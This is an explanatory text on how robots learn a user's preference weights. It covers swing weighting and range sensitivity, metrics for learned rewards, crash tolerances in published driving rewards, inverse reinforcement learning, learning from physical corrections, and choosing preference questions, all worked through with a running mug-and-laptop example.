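In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2007) conclude from this that an analyst can find each u_i by asking about one attribute at a time. The weights, however, require two questions about complete outcomes for each attribute, or one if the analyst measures everything from the worst outcome.

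Swing weighting is a method of eliciting weights that accounts for the range of each attribute. The analyst describes to Ana a path that is as bad as possible on every attribute. It takes 60 seconds, goes right over the laptop and brushes against her. The analyst then asks which single attribute she would move from its worst level to its best. Ana picks the laptop, and the analyst gives that improvement 100 points. Ana rates the other improvements against it, say 50 points for time and 17 for distance from her. Dividing by the total of 167 gives weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the time scale ran to three minutes, Ana would be rating a saving of three minutes instead of one, and should give it 150 points.

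### What people do when they state importance

Most people can say how important price is to them before they hear the prices. This is a problem for using their answers as weights, because in theory an attribute's weight should depend on its range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and tested whether people's weights changed as the theory requires. They compared a direct method, based on stated ratios of importance, with estimating the weights by regression. People's weights changed too little under both methods, though the regression weights came closer to the required change.

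Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index of range sensitivity, which is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. At the mean, Ana would raise her weight on time from 0.30 to about 0.42 when the scale triples, whereas a full adjustment would raise it to 0.56.

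Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) found even less adjustment in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*. They asked psychology students to evaluate five flats and five sites for a natural gas plant, each described by six attributes. The students gave the least important attribute 10 points and the others multiples of that. They then repeated the task after the researchers had widened or narrowed the range of one attribute. Although the researchers had told them to take ranges into account, the 20 students with usable data changed that attribute's weight in the right direction in only 19 of 40 cases, and by the right amount in one. The required changes were small, so some of the errors may be noise.

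For a clearer test, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt described three cars by fuel economy and weight, with fuel economy counting twice as much as weight. Then they doubled every car's miles per gallon. By their rule, the ratio of the importance weights should have risen from 2 to 4. Of the 34 students in the first group, 24 said that the importance weights should not change, and five gave the correct answer. A second group received a hint that they should change, and two-thirds of its usable answers changed them in the wrong direction.

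The "correct" answer is debatable, though, because it assumes that each extra mile per gallon is worth the same. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so somebody who cares about fuel costs should *halve* the relative weight. Some of the students who seemed to get the direction wrong may have been thinking about fuel costs.

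How people respond depends heavily on the question. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. Fischer proposed that people take ranges into account when the task makes them compare gains on one attribute with gains on another. This is encouraging for robots that learn from choices between paths, since each choice trades off definite amounts. A robot that asks its user to set sliders for the "importance" of speed and safety uses the least reliable of the three methods.

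Monat instead thinks that people have stable importance weights, which apply to ranges they know from experience, and that analysts should fit the scales to those weights. The analyst would ask what prices the person considers terrible and excellent, and use those as the ends of the scale. Some evidence supports him. Beattie and Baron, whose 1991 work he reviews, found no range sensitivity in five of six experiments, and the exception used invented scales that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. In Monat's own three experiments, his method did better than swing weighting in two and matched it in the third. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others, so it's doubtful that using the range a person has in mind solves the problem.

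Bad weights do not always lead to bad decisions. In the experiment with flats and gas plants, the students' revised weights led to a different best option than the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. The danger is greatest when a heavily weighted attribute barely varies. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and the three cars on offer cost between $15,900 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches this $200 difference over the whole scale and keeps the weight at 0.7, the cheapest car wins easily, even though it is the worst or joint worst on every other attribute.

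### What a robot can and cannot learn from choices

A robot that watches a user's choices doesn't have to ask how important each feature is, but it can't learn everything about the weights this way. For example, it can't learn their overall size, because multiplying all of them by ten changes no ranking. The Boltzmann model doesn't solve this, because it multiplies the weights by β, so weights ten times as large with a β one tenth the size give the same choice probabilities. The robot can estimate the product from how consistently Ana chooses, but it can't separate the two factors.

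This also limits comparisons between people. Ana's laptop weight is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.2, so Ana would give up more time to protect a laptop, but she would not necessarily be more upset by a spill. Ben might mind the spill more than she does and still have the lower weight because he minds delays much more.

A feature that has the same value in every option also leaves no trace. Paths B and C both expose the laptop by 0.1, so when Ana chooses between them, the laptop adds the same amount to both costs and cancels out. If she chooses B and makes no mistakes, the robot learns only that

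0.5 w_person ≤ 0.4 w_time

and she would have made the same choice with any weight on the laptop. If every path the robot ever shows her has the same exposure, its estimate of that weight comes from its starting assumptions and not from her. A small learned weight is therefore evidence of indifference only if the person has chosen between options that differ in that feature. Even then, features that always vary together can hide each other's weights.

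### How to score learned weights

To test a learning method, researchers often simulate a user with known weights and see how close the robot gets. There are several ways to measure "close", which Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review. One common score is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true weights w and the estimate w′:

alignment = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

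Alignment equals 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional, so it correctly ignores their overall size. However, it still depends on the units. The alignment between Ana's weights and Ben's is 0.68, but it rises to 0.95 if the designer measures time in seconds, even though Ana and Ben still want different paths. It rises because the weights on time become tiny, so the difference between them barely affects the alignment.

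Other scores are based on the path the robot chooses with the estimated weights. Two examples are regret and relative reward, which is the user's reward for this path divided by her reward for her best one. These scores measure what the user cares about, but only for one scene, and they depend on the planner. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that judging a reward by the behaviour it leads to confuses faults in the reward with faults in the search for good behaviour.

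Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so researchers can instead check how well the estimated weights predict choices left out of the training data. The result depends on which choices they leave out. If one path in each pair is obviously better, even poor weights will predict the choices well.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give a small example in which two estimates have the same alignment but very different regret. A robot drives to a goal along a smooth curve, and the user cares equally about the path being short and being gentle, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98. In one scene, the first has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. When the goal moves, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second has none.

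Of the mug paths, path B is best for a user whose true weights for time, laptop and person are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

| Estimated weights | Alignment | Robot's path | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) | 0.995 | A | 0.03 |
| (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | 0.60 | B | 0 |

With the nearly perfect estimate, the robot carries the mug over the laptop, while with the poor one it takes the right path. Each path is best for a whole region of weights, so an error of any size changes the path only if it puts the estimate in a different region from the true weights.

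Close to a border, though, the user is almost indifferent between the two paths, so the mistake in the first row loses little reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that this lost reward, or regret, has no upper limit even when the alignment is very close to 1. This can only happen if the features have no limit, for example if detours can be arbitrarily long. If all features lie between 0 and 1, the regret can't exceed the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, which is 0.1 in the first row. This is because the robot's path scores at least as well as the user's best path under the estimated weights, so any regret must come from the difference between the estimated weights and the user's true weights.

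Wilde and Alonso-Mora also measured how closely the scores agree, using simulations of a mobile robot, a car and an arm serving drinks. They drew random sets of weights, 100 at a time, and treated each set as a possible estimate of the others. The correlation between alignment and relative reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. Relative reward in one scene predicted relative reward in another poorly for the mobile robot (0.44) and the car (0.48), but well for the arm (0.80). Most random estimates are much worse than those a learning method would produce, so the figures may differ for estimates that are nearly right. Still, if a paper reports only alignment, or only the regret in its training scene, readers can't be sure how well the robot would serve its user in other scenes.

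### Crash tolerances in driving rewards

When designers choose weights by hand, converting them into exchange rates can expose serious mistakes. Take a driving reward that gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts c points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that arrives earns 10 points, a car that crashes halfway earns 5 − c, and a car that stays parked earns 0. If c is less than 5, crashing halfway scores better than staying parked. For a larger c, there is some probability p of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as not driving:

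10p + (5 − c)(1 − p) = 0

At this value of p, the car averages one crash every c kilometres. With a reward of 1 and a crash penalty of 20, driving is worthwhile for any car that crashes less than once every 20 kilometres, so the penalty is less strict than it may look.

In 2021, Knox and colleagues applied these checks to published rewards for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, studied 10 closely, and could do the calculation for nine. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to a trip that crashes halfway than to staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, it was acceptable to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

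The teams behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or features until the car learned to drive acceptably. Weights chosen this way reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn, and the teams could choose them without deciding how many kilometres of driving a crash is worth. One argument for a low crash penalty is that a car that starts training with a high one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

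*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score that measures how well a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories, such as a risky trip and a safe one, match the preferences that a reward function implies.

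## How can a robot learn weights from demonstrations and corrections?

The teams that designed those driving rewards adjusted the weights by hand until the car behaved well. A robot can adjust its own weights if it has a person's behaviour to learn from. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward that would explain the behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour.

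Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits anything Ana does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. A program can list a separate reward for each state when there are only a few, but a robot arm has infinitely many states, and searching through every possible function of the state is impractical. So Ng and Russell fixed the features and searched only for the weights.

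This also makes behaviours easy to compare. The expected total reward of any behaviour is a weighted sum with the same weights, so saying that one behaviour is at least as good as another gives a linear inequality in the weights. A standard linear program can find weights that satisfy many such inequalities.

One of Ng and Russell's algorithms needs only sample trajectories, not what the demonstrator would do in every state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that having only trajectories is more common in applied work, especially with data from people.

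### Matching the demonstrator's features

Suppose Ana guides the arm past her laptop 20 times. She takes path B 13 times, path C six times, and path A once, when she is careless. Her average scores for time, laptop and person are (0.70, 0.14, 0.34). Abbeel and Ng call such averages feature expectations. Their full definition adds up the features over all the time steps, with a discount γ below 1 that makes later steps count less:

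μ = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) ]

If the robot reproduces these averages, it serves Ana as well as her own demonstrations did, even if it never finds out her weights. The expected total reward of any behaviour is

E[ Σ_t γ^t w · φ(s_t) ] = w · E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) ] = w · μ

This is where linearity does the work. The weights are constants that multiply the features, so they can move outside the expectation, and μ then contains everything about the behaviour that affects its value. If the robot's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two values differ by

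|w · μ_robot − w · μ_demo| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_robot − μ_demo‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second requires the weight vector to have length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng guarantee this by assuming that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which is true of Ana's, Ben's and Cai's weights.

A robot that always takes path B scores (0.6, 0.1, 0.5), which is 0.19 away from Ana's averages. The robot can therefore do at most 0.19 worse than the demonstrations, whoever gave them. Under Ana's true weights, its cost is 0.29, slightly better than her 0.33, because it never takes path A by mistake. If Cai had given the same demonstrations, the robot would do 0.07 worse than the demonstrations.

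The guarantee fails for people whose preferences are not linear in the features. The two mug lotteries in the discussion of additive independence had the same feature expectations, but only one of them spilled coffee. A robot that matches feature expectations could end up with either. The guarantee also fails for curved preferences, because feature expectations record only the average of each feature. Ana valued distances of 20, 30 and 40 cm from the laptop at 0, 2 and 3. Staying at 30 cm is therefore worth 2 to her, while alternating between 20 and 40 cm is worth only 1.5, even though the average distance is the same. Small departures from linearity do less harm. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum plus a leftover that the features miss, the extra loss is at most proportional to the leftover's largest size.

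To find a behaviour that matches, their algorithm alternates between guessing weights and planning:

1. Start with any behaviour.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every behaviour found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, plan the best behaviour for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

With the three mug paths, the algorithm starts from A, and its first guess at Ana's cost weights is proportional to (−0.50, 0.76, −0.04). The weight on time is negative, as if she enjoyed delays, because her demonstrations were slower than path A. The best path for these weights is C. The second guess is proportional to (0.08, 0.18, −0.26), as if she liked having the robot close to her, and the best path for it is B. Choosing at random among A, B and C with probabilities of 5%, 65% and 30% now matches her averages exactly,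 so the algorithm stops.

Neither guess is close to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee covers performance and that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. In this example, the robot also copies Ana's one careless trip in 20. Abbeel and Ng's alternative is for the designer to inspect the collection and pick one behaviour, which here would be path B.

Their theorem shows that, with three features, about 2,900 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss to at most 10% of the largest possible total reward with 95% confidence. A single user could hardly supply that many, but this is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough.

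### The maximum-entropy update

With only three paths, a single set of probabilities matches Ana's averages. With thousands of paths, a great many do, and some of them strongly favour particular paths for no reason that the features can explain. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching the averages. It has the form

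P(ξ) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ)) over all paths. This is the Boltzmann choice model again, with β absorbed into the weights.

The robot now looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If φ̄ is the average of the demonstrated features, the average log probability of a demonstration is

L(w) = w · φ̄ − log Z(w)

The derivative of the first term with respect to w_i is φ̄_i. The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ_ξ φ_i(ξ) exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w), which is Σ_ξ P(ξ) φ_i(ξ), the average of feature i that the current weights predict. The robot can therefore improve its weights by repeating

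w_i ← w_i + α (demonstrated average of φ_i − expected average of φ_i)

where α is a small step size. If people show more of a feature than the robot expects from them, its weight goes up. When the environment responds predictably, L has no false peaks, so small steps lead to the best fit, and there the demonstrated and expected averages are equal. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies.

For costs, the update has the opposite sign. Suppose the robot starts with Ben's weights and β = 10, so its cost weights for time, the laptop and closeness are (7, 2, 1). It expects path A 79% of the time and average scores of (0.29, 0.73, 0.33), compared with Ana's (0.70, 0.14, 0.34). With a step size of 1, the weight on time falls by 0.41, the weight on the laptop rises by 0.59, and the weight on closeness barely changes.

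Computing the expected averages is the hard part, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by working backwards from the end of the task to find how likely each action is in each state, then forwards from the start to calculate how often the robot would visit each state. If actions have random results, they also have to assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a later version of the method based on causal entropy.

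### The same behaviour from different weights

If the robot keeps updating from (7, 2, 1), it settles at about (4.0, 5.6, 1.6). Divided by their total, these weights are (0.35, 0.50, 0.15), which is fairly close to Ana's. If it starts from zero, it settles at about (−0.3, 2.6, −1.8). Both sets of weights predict Ana's choices exactly (5% A, 65% B and 30% C), but the negative weights in the second set imply that she enjoys delays and having the robot close.

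This happens because adding 1.25 to the weight on time, 0.875 to the weight on the laptop and 1 to the weight on closeness raises the cost of every path by the same amount, about 1.34. The predicted choices stay the same, so no number of demonstrations with these three paths can reveal the change, and the robot keeps its initial estimate of the weights in that direction.

The two robots behave differently once the options change. If a fourth path opens up with scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), which is slower than B and much closer to Ana, the robot that started with Ben's weights avoids it, but the one that started from zero takes it, even though it had imitated her perfectly until then. A designer can rule out this mistake by forbidding negative cost weights, but many sets of positive weights also fit Ana's demonstrations. To narrow them down, she would have to demonstrate the task in rooms where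 the features trade off differently. Even that may not help if she ignored one of the features while demonstrating.

### Maximum entropy with taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They divided the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They represented each trip as a path through a road network of over 300,000 segments, and used 22 features to count the miles on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn. They learned the weights from a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

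| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The learned weights clearly do better than assuming that drivers just want the fastest route. Their advantage over the other learning methods is smaller, though Ziebart and colleagues report that it is statistically significant. They also suggest that a system could personalise its routes by watching a single user, but the comparison doesn't test this because the weights reflect the pooled preferences of 25 drivers.

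The "choice at each junction" row applies a Boltzmann model to single actions instead of whole paths. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The path model gives each route a third of the probability. The junction model gives the separate route half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues criticize the junction model for this, since equally good routes should be equally likely. But if the two routes that share a road are nearly identical, the junction model may be closer to what people do, because the path model counts near-copies as separate options. This is also why adding a near-copy of path B distorted the predictions for Ana.

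### Learning from a push

Demonstrating a motion well is hard. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, writes that demonstrations to robots often fall short of what the person wants because remote controls are difficult to use, robot arms have many joints, and people have cognitive limits. He mostly has people compare trajectories instead. Another option is to let the robot try the task, so that the person only has to notice what is wrong and push the robot to correct it.

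Older controllers give way to a push and then return to the original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about the weights. In their 2017 method, the robot moves along its planned path like a stiff spring, which lets a person displace it. When somebody pushes, the robot responds in three steps:

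1. It spreads the displacement smoothly along the rest of the planned path, to estimate the path the person wants.
2. It compares the feature totals of the two paths and changes its weights.
3. It plans the rest of the motion with the new weights.

The update in the second step is

w ← w + α [ φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path) ]

This update closely resembles the maximum-entropy update, and Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from the same model of choice. They assume that people trade off the reward of the corrected path against the effort of pushing. An exact calculation would again require averaging over every possible path, many times a second. They instead use an approximation around the robot's current plan, which replaces the expected feature totals with the totals for that one path. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. The step size α comes from the robot's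 starting assumptions about the weights. A small α means that those assumptions strongly favor the initial weights, so the robot moves away from them slowly.

The researchers tested the method with a seven-jointed arm on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower over the table, and avoiding a laptop. The robot started each task with the wrong weights. Participants saw the desired motion and tried to get the robot to perform it with as little pushing as possible. Compared with a controller that gives way and then returns to its plan, learning significantly reduced the total effort and the time spent pushing in all three tasks. This is a weak comparison because the other controller never learns. The researchers also chose the desired motion because they had no access to each person's own preferences, so the study doesn't show whether the robot would have learned those.

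### One feature at a time

A push usually changes more than the person has in mind. Suppose the robot holds Ben's cost weights, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and plans path A, and Ana pushes it over to path B to protect her laptop. The scores for time, laptop and person change by (0.4, −0.8, 0.2). With a step size of 0.5, and with the sign reversed for costs, the new weights are

(0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − 0.5 × (0.4, −0.8, 0.2) = (0.5, 0.6, 0.0)

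The robot now chooses path B, as Ana wanted. But because path B passes nearer to her than path A does, the robot also now gives no weight to how close it comes to her. It would choose a path with scores of (0.55, 0.1, 1.0), which is three seconds faster than B but brushes against her.

According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), Bajcsy, Dragan and two researchers at Rice University addressed this problem in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. They started from the premise that real users don't give ideal corrections, so the robot has to work out which features a push was meant to correct.

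A simple rule of this kind updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. Ana's push changed the laptop feature the most, so the weights become (0.7, 0.6, 0.1). The robot again chooses path B, and it now rejects the path that brushes against her.

The rule also discards good evidence. Ana minds delays less than Ben does, and she showed this by accepting a slower path when she pushed the robot. Updating every weight correctly lowered the weight on time. The full update also aligns better with her true weights (0.96 against 0.92), although only the full update makes the robot brush against her. Which feature "changed the most" also depends on the units. If the designer measures time in seconds, time changes by 24 and the laptop score by 0.8, so the robot concludes that the push was about time.

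The one-feature rule has the most trouble when one push is meant to correct two things. Suppose Cai, who minds both the spill risk and the robot's closeness, pushes the same robot from path A to path C. The scores change by (0.8, −0.8, −0.3). A full update gives weights of (0.3, 0.6, 0.25), and the robot takes path C, which scores only slightly better than B. Under the one-feature rule, time and the laptop tie for the largest change. If the robot picks the laptop, its weights become (0.7, 0.6, 0.1) and it takes path B. A second push, from B to C, raises the weight on closeness only to 0.35, so Cai has to push a third time to get path C.

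Updating one feature's weight per correction suits people who fix one problem with each push, and users who know the robot learns this way can learn to do that. If a user tries to fix everything in one movement, the robot will be slow to respond.

Neither kind of update can detect when a push is about something outside the feature list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes treating a push as probably about something else if the person could have produced the same change in the known features with much less effort. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, go further and combine demonstrations, corrections and preferences without assuming anything about the task in advance.

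### Learning from the user's own work

People working alongside a robot reveal their preferences even when they aren't trying to teach it. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a robot that passes ingredients to a person making a pizza. If the person puts on the cheese while the sauce is also within reach, they probably want the cheese on first, and the robot should pass the ingredients in that order.

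The method assumes that the same weights apply to both partners. Apart from a known reward for finishing the pizza, the person's action earns w · φ_H and the robot's earns w · φ_R, where φ_H and φ_R measure the same concerns in each partner's actions. Six of the eight weights are for the order of ingredients, and two are for how many may be on the worktop at once. Each time the person acts, the robot treats the action as a Boltzmann choice among the actions available to them at that moment. The person can also press a button to approve or reject the robot's last action. Approval counts as choosing that action over the others, and rejection counts as choosing the others over it. The update again compares the average features of the accepted actions with the average features of all the available actions.

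In simulations of 100 users making ten pizzas each, the robot learned the weights better from the person's actions and button presses together than from either alone. The final distance between the estimated and true weights averaged 0.15 with both, 0.24 with actions only and 0.25 with buttons only. The simulated users pressed a button after every robot action and never made a mistake. The robot learned less well when it had the wrong value for β, which describes how consistently the user acts.

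The results with people were much weaker. Twenty-one participants, most of them students, each made three pizzas, and the researchers ran the learning algorithm afterwards on the recorded data.

| Input | Error in the weights | Robot actions that conflict with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.01 | 47% |
| Person's actions only | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

The type of input had no statistically significant overall effect on the error (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. Using button presses as well as the person's actions reduced the error slightly but did not reduce the conflicts. All three errors are several times larger than in the simulations, perhaps because there were fewer pizzas and real button presses are rarer and less reliable. The results weakly suggest that the robot can learn roughly as much from watching people work as from the feedback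 they give on purpose.

Each participant picked a "true" preference from a list, and the experimenter made sure they understood it. As in the earlier studies, then, the preference was not quite the participant's own. This gave the researchers known weights to compare with, but it also meant that the eight features could express every preference.

A further assumption is that partners share the same weights, which is risky outside the kitchen. Ana may carry a full mug straight over her laptop because she trusts her own hands. A robot that learns from this will infer that she doesn't mind the risk of a spill and take path A.

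## How can a robot learn weights by asking questions?

A robot can avoid this mistake by showing Ana two paths for its own arm and asking which she prefers. People don't always want a machine to behave as they do. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) cites earlier research in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car that drove like them but preferred a more defensive one.

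Comparing two paths is also easier than demonstrating one, but it gives the robot less to learn from. Wilde and colleagues point out that an answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. A user who gives up after 20 questions provides at most 20 bits, and far fewer if the robot chooses its questions badly. Much of the research is about how to choose the next question.

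### Each answer cuts the space of weights

Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. If the reward is linear, a person who never makes mistakes prefers path P to path Q when

w · [φ(P) − φ(Q)] ≥ 0

The two paths are equally good for all weights that make the left side zero. With three features, these weights form a plane. The plane passes through the origin because every path is equally good when all the weights are zero. From Ana's answer, the robot learns which side of the plane her weights are on. Only the difference between the two paths' features matters, so two very different pairs of paths can amount to the same question.

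In the mug example, all the weights are positive and their overall size doesn't matter, so the robot can scale them to add up to 1. Every possible user is then a point in a triangle whose corners represent people who care only about time, only about the laptop, or only about their distance from the robot. Each question divides the triangle along a straight line, and the user's answer rules out one side. If she prefers B to A, this rules out Ben and Cai and leaves 53% of the triangle. If she also prefers B to C, 21% remains.

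The weight on the laptop could still be anything from 0.28 to 1. But path B is best for every set of weights in the remaining region, so more questions about these three paths can't change which one the robot picks.

### Allowing for mistakes

If people sometimes give the wrong answer, the robot can't discard all the weights on one side of the plane. With the Boltzmann choice model, it instead makes weights far over on the wrong side very unlikely and lowers the probability of weights just across the plane only a little. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would give this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

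Suppose the robot knows that its user is Ana, Ben or Cai, considers them equally likely, and assumes β = 10. The user prefers B to A.

| User | Before | Chance of preferring B to A | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.333 | 0.968 | 0.323 | 0.618 |
| Ben | 0.333 | 0.198 | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| Cai | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.134 | 0.256 |

The user is now probably Ana, but the robot can't rule out Cai. Cai would often answer B despite slightly preferring A, because the two costs are so close (0.40 for A and 0.44 for B).

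Now suppose the same user prefers C to B. None of the three would give both answers without a mistake, so a robot that assumed perfect answers would have no candidates left. This robot gives Cai a probability of about 52%, Ana 46% and Ben less than 3%. It can recover from a wrong answer because it never reduces anybody's probability to zero.

When the weights are continuous, the robot can draw a large random sample from the posterior and treat each sampled set as one possible user's weights.

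### Choosing the next question

Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 method chooses the question that it expects to remove the most volume from the space of weights. For a person who makes no mistakes, the best question cuts the remaining region in half. For a person who makes some, the robot removes part of each possibility. If Ben has a 20% chance of giving a certain answer, that answer removes 80% of his probability. In the version that Basu and colleagues use, the expected removal is

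Σ_a p(a) [1 − p(a)]

where p(a) is the overall probability that the robot gives to answer a. With two possible answers, the maximum is 0.5, which a question reaches when the robot thinks both answers equally likely.

If the robot shows Ana the same path twice, each answer has a probability of one half, so the question gets the highest possible score even though the robot learns nothing from her answer. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library of these methods, notes that later researchers found volume removal ill-posed and identified cases where it fails.

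*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) introduced a criterion based on information gain, which is the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Measured in bits, with H for entropy, it equals

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

A question's score is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. A good question is therefore one the robot can't answer but the person would find easy, whatever their weights. If the two paths are identical, both uncertainties equal one bit and the score is zero.

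Wilde and colleagues also describe a criterion that Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed in 2020, which is based on how bad it would be to mistake one possible user for another. For each pair of possible users, the robot finds the best path for each user. It adds the regret of giving each user the other's path, and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both users. It then shows the two paths for which this product is largest.

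Here are the scores for the mug paths, assuming all three users are equally likely. The regret column leaves out the probabilities because they are the same for every pair.

| Question | Volume removed | Information (bits) | Sum of regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | **0.499** | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| B or C? | 0.493 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| A or C? | 0.477 | **0.60** | **0.55** |
| The same path twice | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

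Even without the trick question, volume removal chooses poorly. It picks "A or B?" because the robot's prediction is closest to even, but part of that uncertainty comes from Cai, who would answer almost at random. All three users have a clear preference between A and C, so the robot would learn more from asking "A or C?"

Suppose the user answers C. The probabilities become 52% for Ana, 47% for Cai and 1% for Ben, and the two better methods now favour different questions. Information gain favours "A or B?", which Ana would almost always answer the same way. The regret method favours "B or C?" because the robot would take path B for Ana and path C for Cai. It gives no value to distinguishing users who want the same path, since confusing them wouldn't make the robot's choice any worse.

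A robot can also ask for the best of several paths, and *APReL* mentions an extension of volume removal to such questions. It would hardly help in this example, because choosing from A, B and C yields 0.63 bits, compared with 0.60 for A and C alone, and the person has to study a third path. Other methods use questions about features that the person may have neglected, or about whether a weight changes with the context.

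In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), simulated users answered questions about driving, tossing an object, moving a robot arm and a simpler control problem. The robot learned significantly better with information gain than with volume removal. Letting the users answer "about equal" helped volume removal a lot, though information gain still learned faster. It makes sense that this option helped, because a user who sees two nearly identical paths will predictably answer "about equal", which lowers the question's score for volume removal.

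Wilde and colleagues compared information gain, the regret method and random questions in a driving simulation with ten features. They drew 71 sets of true weights and simulated four users for each, who could also answer "about equal". The results after 20 questions were as follows.

| Choice of questions | Alignment with true weights | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.97 |
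| Largest regret | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The regret method did barely better than random questions on alignment, but it did as well as information gain on how good the resulting drive was for the user. This is expected, because the method ignores errors in the weights that don't affect the path. Random questions also did fairly well, so a robot with a patient user and only a few sensible paths may not need a clever method.

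### Asking how much better

A user who slightly prefers B and one who would hate A give the same answer to "A or B?". Wilde and colleagues therefore let people answer with a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer Q) to 1 (strongly prefer P). In their model, a person without noise sets it to

ψ = [R(P) − R(Q)] / (α δ)

where δ is the largest difference in reward between any two paths, by that person's own weights. The number α, between 0 and 1, says how much of this difference it takes for the person to push the slider all the way. If the formula gives a value beyond −1 or 1, the slider stays at the end.

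For Ana, the largest difference is between B and A, 0.34. If α = 1, she moves the slider all the way for that pair, but only to about 0.2 for B and C, whose costs differ by 0.07. From her choice of B over C, the robot would learn only that 0.4 w_time is at least 0.5 w_person. From the slider, it learns that

0.4 w_time − 0.5 w_person = 0.2 α δ

An equation narrows the possible weights to a flat slice through the region that an inequality would leave. The robot doesn't know α or δ, but they always appear multiplied together, so it can treat their product as one more unknown and learn it along with the weights. People don't place sliders exactly, so the full model adds random noise to the position and rounds it to the nearest mark.

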